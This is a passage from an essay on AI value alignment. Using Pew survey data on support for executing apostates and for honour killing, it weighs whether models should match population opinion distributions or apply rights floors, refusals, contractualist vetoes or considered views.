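A rights floor is one way to specify the restrictions. The developer lists certain basic rights and removes every answer that endorses violating them, however many people gave it. If r is the total share that the floor removes, each remaining answer gets a new share:

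new share = old share / (1 − r)

Here is the calculation for Afghan Muslims' answers about relatives killing a woman who "brings dishonor" to her family, with the right to life as the floor.

| Answer | Survey | After removing endorsing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Often or sometimes justified | 60% | 0% |
| Rarely justified, or no answer | 16% | 40% |
| Never justified | 24% | 60% |

The floor removes the 60% who endorsed the killing, so r is 0.60. The share who condemn it outright by answering "never" rises from 24% to 0.24/0.40, which is coincidentally also 60%. Afghans' views haven't changed, so a developer who called the new distribution "Afghan opinion" would mislead people.

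The ambiguity of "rarely" is a further problem, because a strict right to life allows no exception for family honour. If the developer also removes "rarely", and everybody in the 16% gave that answer, "never" rises to 100%. With a floor, the choice of cut-off therefore determines which answers the model may output.

Rescaling also moves the target away from the survey results. The total variation distance between the original and filtered targets always equals the share of answers removed, so it is 0.01 for executing apostates in Kazakhstan and 0.88 in Egypt. The floor therefore distorts public opinion most where support for killing the people it protects is highest. The filtered Egyptian target would assign about 91% probability to opposing the penalty, based on the answers of roughly 200 of the 1,798 Muslims in the sample.

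The developer could instead turn the removed share into refusals. The Egyptian model would then decline to answer about 89% of the time and oppose the penalty 10% of the time. This version and the rescaled one would be equally close to the survey by total variation, the usual measure of matching, so that measure gives no reason to prefer either. Refusals are better at showing that something is missing, especially if the model explains why. Whichever method a developer chooses, publishing r next to the filtered target would let researchers see how much of the population's opinion the floor had removed.

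### Which rights, and whose

The right to life alone doesn't clearly rule out executing apostates, because international human rights law still lets states use the death penalty for the most serious crimes, and a supporter of the penalty could say that apostasy is one. A floor that rules out these executions therefore has to rely largely on freedom of religion, which in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights explicitly includes the freedom to change religion. That freedom doesn't protect an adulterer from stoning, so a floor that covers stoning also needs a rule that consensual sex can't count as one of the most serious crimes.

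A developer also has to apply the floor to everybody. A strict right to life might remove the answer of the 69% of Americans who endorsed military force against a threatening country that had not attacked theirs. There are reasons to treat that answer differently, but if a company kept it without explaining why and deleted the Egyptian answer, people would be right to suspect the company of favoring familiar opinions over foreign ones.

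This suspicion leads to the main objection to the floor, which is that it restores the imposed values pluralism was meant to avoid. A company's list of rights overrides the views of 88% of a population, and the people who write the list are unlikely to be Egyptian or Afghan. Ratto and colleagues ask of any window of reasonable views, "what counts as 'reasonable,' and for whom?"

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers a reply based on human rights. He draws on the American philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with very different beliefs endorse the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Gabriel reports that several theorists think human rights already have such a consensus, supported by arguments in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. If they are right, a floor based on human rights imposes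 nothing on people, because they already accept it.

Pew's results make that reply difficult for apostasy. Egyptians may agree that everyone has a right to life and that religion should be free, but most Egyptian Muslims in the survey still favoured executing converts. If the consensus means actual agreement, it fails in this case, and the rights floor becomes another popularity threshold. If it means that people ought to agree, the argument is circular, because the developer has assumed that the majority is wrong, which the floor was supposed to justify. Gabriel himself notes related limits: people endorse rights against harm more widely than rights to goods and services, and human rights doctrine mainly concerns how states treat individuals. That focus suits an apostasy law better than a killing by relatives.

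Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism is a better defence. He thought that free people would always disagree about religion and how to live, and that evidence and argument alone would not end the disagreement. But he did not conclude that every view has an equal claim to shape the rules people live under. He started from the premise that people are free and equal, and looked for terms that such people could reasonably accept. A Muslim and an atheist can both accept a rule that lets each of them keep or change their beliefs, but a convert can't reasonably accept a rule that lets others kill him for converting.

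Rawls's veil of ignorance makes the argument more concrete. Behind the veil, people choose rules for an AI system without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. Any of them might turn out to be one of the Egyptians who favour the penalty, or the man whose brother has found him out. A rule against endorsing the execution would deprive the supporter of some agreement from a machine, while a rule that allowed it might contribute to the man's death. Gabriel doesn't apply the veil to apostasy, but it is hard to see why anyone behind it would choose the rule that allows the endorsement.

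A devout supporter of the penalty can still object to the veil. If he believes that apostasy destroys souls or communities, a procedure that makes him set that belief aside rules out his position from the start. This objection is fair, and it shows that Rawls's argument is still partly circular. It is less circular, though, because it now needs only the premise that the convert counts as everyone's equal. Distributional pluralism needs a similar premise, since it gives every respondent's answer the same weight, and the obvious reason for doing so is that people are equals. It would be odd to rely on equality when counting the supporters of an execution but not when considering the person they want to execute.

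### A floor without moral premises

Kazeev and Phan try to avoid the charge of imposed values in another way. Their floor is that a model must be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It includes no list of rights, and they allow pluralism above it. They concede that the choice of these standards comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each has an external benchmark: accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against results, honesty against the model's own probabilities, and lawfulness against predictable application.

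This floor works for honour killing wherever murder law covers it, because a model that endorsed the killing would be endorsing a crime. It works poorly for apostasy, because a state could execute converts under a clear law that it applied equally to everyone. Someone could favour that law without being dishonest or wrong about any fact. Kazeev and Phan say that they don't require obedience to every statute, but they define the rule of law by how predictably officials apply rules, not by what the rules contain. They also say that values without an external benchmark "must be aggregated". If the punishment for leaving a religion is such a value, aggregation produces the same 88% again.

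Kazeev and Phan clearly don't want that result, since they list support for death for apostasy among the popular values that make matching dangerous. But accuracy, honesty and lawfulness aren't enough to exclude it. A developer who wants a floor that protects converts has to include a moral premise about converts, and it's more honest to state that premise than to present the floor as technical. Kazeev and Phan usefully advise developers to publish the floor in numbered versions, with the reasons for it, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it.

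### Denying that polls can settle the question

The most basic objection to the approach is that no amount of public support can make it right to kill a convert. Philosophers often trace this objection to David Hume, who observed that facts alone cannot establish what anyone ought to do. Gabriel applies the point to AI, arguing that a model can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices and beliefs, because these might be mistaken. Someone still has to choose whose behaviour the model learns from and whether to leave out people whose conduct is plainly unethical.

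In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) argues that a recorded preference might express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the system, and that no amount of further behavioural data could resolve the ambiguity. The second claim is too strong, because better surveys can help to separate sincere support from conformity and misunderstanding. But they can't show whether a sincere supporter of the penalty is right, and that is the part of his argument that matters here.

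Hume's point doesn't refute distributional pluralism by itself, however. A defender can supply the missing premise and argue like this:

1. A model ought to give each answer as often as the reference population gives it.
2. Egyptian Muslims favoured executing apostates 88% of the time.
3. Therefore a model for Egyptian Muslims ought to favour it 88% of the time.

This argument is valid, and it moves from facts to an "ought" through an explicit moral premise. Spizzirri considers a similar reply, in which a developer assumes a moral framework and uses data only to fill in the details. He answers that the assumption is itself a moral commitment. He is right, so the first premise needs its own defence. People can test it by what it implies. If the conclusion is unacceptable and the survey is accurate, the first premise must be false, at least as a general rule for what models should say. The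 survey results are therefore a source of counterexamples to the premise.

Polls may also be poor evidence about right and wrong. Support for the penalty varied so widely between countries that, if there is one correct answer, majorities in some countries are wrong. A relativist could say that the correct answer differs by country, but Gabriel argues that letting whoever governs a territory decide how AI is used there would be naive relativism. He thinks AI may need constraints against practices that are oppressive or harmful to human life, even where most people support them.

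Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat the preferences that developers collect as information about what people care about, not as something a system should satisfy. In their example, most annotators don't notice certain forms of discrimination, so a system trained on the majority's judgement will cause harm. They suggest that developers could prioritise the people a decision affects most, or give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. For apostasy, this would reverse the survey's result, because converts have the most to lose and Pew left them out of its reference population.

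Sorensen and colleagues have a tool that shows how much depends on such weights. In a separate proposal for testing models against a "jury", they combine the jurors' ratings with a formula in which a number, α, controls how much the worst-off juror counts:

score = (average of rating^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

When α is 0, the score is a plain average, and as α grows, the score approaches the lowest rating. (The formula is undefined when α is 1, so the geometric mean replaces it.) Suppose 88 jurors rate the reply "favour" at 1 and "oppose" at 0.5, while 12 jurors who might be victims rate "favour" at 0.1 and "oppose" at 1.

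| α | Score for "favour" | Score for "oppose" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Very large | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With the same hundred people's ratings, the formula selects execution when α is 1 and rejects it when α is 2. The ratings don't determine which value of α to use, so the moral decision is made in choosing the formula rather than in the answers. As Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, the method also assumes that different people's ratings are comparable.

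### If not opinion, then whose values?

If critics of polling won't let 88% of a population decide what a model should value, then presumably its developer will decide instead. But a handful of engineers in another country have a weaker claim to speak for Egyptians than Egyptians do. Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not reliably persuade others of it, and that building it into powerful technology could become a form of domination.

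Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the people affected should negotiate the standards for each kind of system. This is contractualism, the family of views that hold rules are legitimate if people could agree to them. Kazeev and Phan object that if many of the negotiators hold harmful values, the procedure may endorse those values. An Egyptian assembly that voted on the rules for a chatbot might well allow it to favour the penalty.

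The objection is decisive against a majority vote, but contractualism does not have to use one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a case in which most users want a model that writes copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders get a veto because others should take their claims seriously. A convert's claim not to be killed is much stronger than a claim to royalties. If copyright holders can reasonably reject a rule that most people want, so can the convert. Believers might ask for their own veto, arguing that apostasy injures the community. Somebody would then have to make a moral judgement between the two claims, but it would be much easier than most because the convert could lose his life.

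The critics can also say that collecting preferences is less democratic than it sounds. Kazeev and Phan point out that a model aligned to "aggregate preference" in practice follows whichever preferences the developer happened to sample with its annotation budget. The developer therefore holds power under every approach considered here, but a published standard at least gives people something specific to dispute.

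### Using considered views instead

A possible compromise is to match the model to the opinions people would hold after learning more and thinking harder. Someone who tells an interviewer they "favour" the penalty may have thought about it for five seconds and may never have met a convert. If people rejected the penalty after hearing from a convert, a model matched to their considered views would give answers that oppose it, and the developer would not have to overrule anybody.

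It isn't clear that they would reject it. Gabriel notes that, for Hume, full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, including harming others. An Egyptian could learn everything about converts and still believe God requires their death. Some philosophers, following Kant, think a fully rational person could not hold such a goal. But that idea of rationality is at least as controversial as the rights floor, and it leads to the same result by defining the disputed answer as irrational.

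Evidence from outside the apostasy debate is mixed. Indonesians' support for capital punishment fell when they considered particular cases, while Americans became more polarised when an AI interviewer questioned them about political violence. Neither study asked people to deliberate about religion, so nobody can predict with confidence how far Egyptian opinion would move, or in which direction.

Even a very successful deliberation might not stop a matching model from endorsing execution. If it changed the minds of nine in ten of the Egyptians who favoured the penalty, support would fall from 88% to 8.8%, and the model would still endorse execution in about one conversation in 11. Using considered views changes the target distribution, but the model must still reproduce whatever remains in it.

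The considered views are also hard to discover. Real deliberation requires people to speak freely, and Egyptians who have left Islam would take a serious risk by speaking at all. Ratto and colleagues, who draw on Jürgen Habermas's theory of deliberation, describe a system in which AI agents with different roles exchange claims and evidence and respond to criticism. A simulated convert could speak there without danger. But the developer would write the roles and choose the rule for ending the debate, so the outcome would partly reflect those choices.

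Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify a deeper difficulty. When people change their minds because they have learned a fact, there is reason to prefer their later view. But when their values themselves change, or adapt to an oppressive environment, neither view is better informed, and a developer needs some further standard to choose between them. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, has the same problem on a larger scale. It would align AI with what humanity would want if people knew more and were more rational and united. Kazeev and Phan object that the test of correctness is still what people would want, so if an idealised humanity endorsed something terrible, the AI would have no grounds for refusing it.

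Considered views are still worth measuring, because doing so would show how much support for killing depends on people not having thought about it. The results might also persuade people who would never accept a company's list of rights. But considered views work better as evidence in a moral argument than as a replacement for one.

### Where the positions really differ

In practice, the four positions disagree about less than their arguments suggest. The table shows what each implies for the Egyptian question.

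| Position | Does a research simulation favour the penalty 88% of the time? | May a public assistant favour it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every answer | Yes | Yes, 88% of the time |
| Match only in research | Yes | The position doesn't say |
| Apply a rights floor to the target | No | No |
| Deny that polls can settle it | Yes, as a description | Not because a poll supports it |

Only the rights floor changes the simulation, and a developer could avoid that by applying the floor only to public assistants. The floor would then provide the rule for those assistants that is missing when matching is merely restricted to research. Someone who thinks polls can't settle moral questions could accept this arrangement if a good moral argument supported the floor. Only someone who wants every answer kept everywhere would still object.

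That person disagrees with the others about what a model does when it answers. If an answer is only a sample from a population, removing some of the population's answers is a kind of censorship. But if the answer is also something a company tells a user, the company is responsible for it, just as a newspaper would be responsible for editorials it chose by drawing readers' letters from a hat.

The other real disagreement, about why the floor has authority, would show up if support for executing apostates spread to nearly everyone in the world. If the floor's authority came from people's actual agreement, the floor would no longer rule out the penalty, and the public assistant could start to endorse it. It would still rule out the penalty if its authority came from the convert's standing as an equal, but its defenders would have to explain to nearly everyone why their opinion didn't count.
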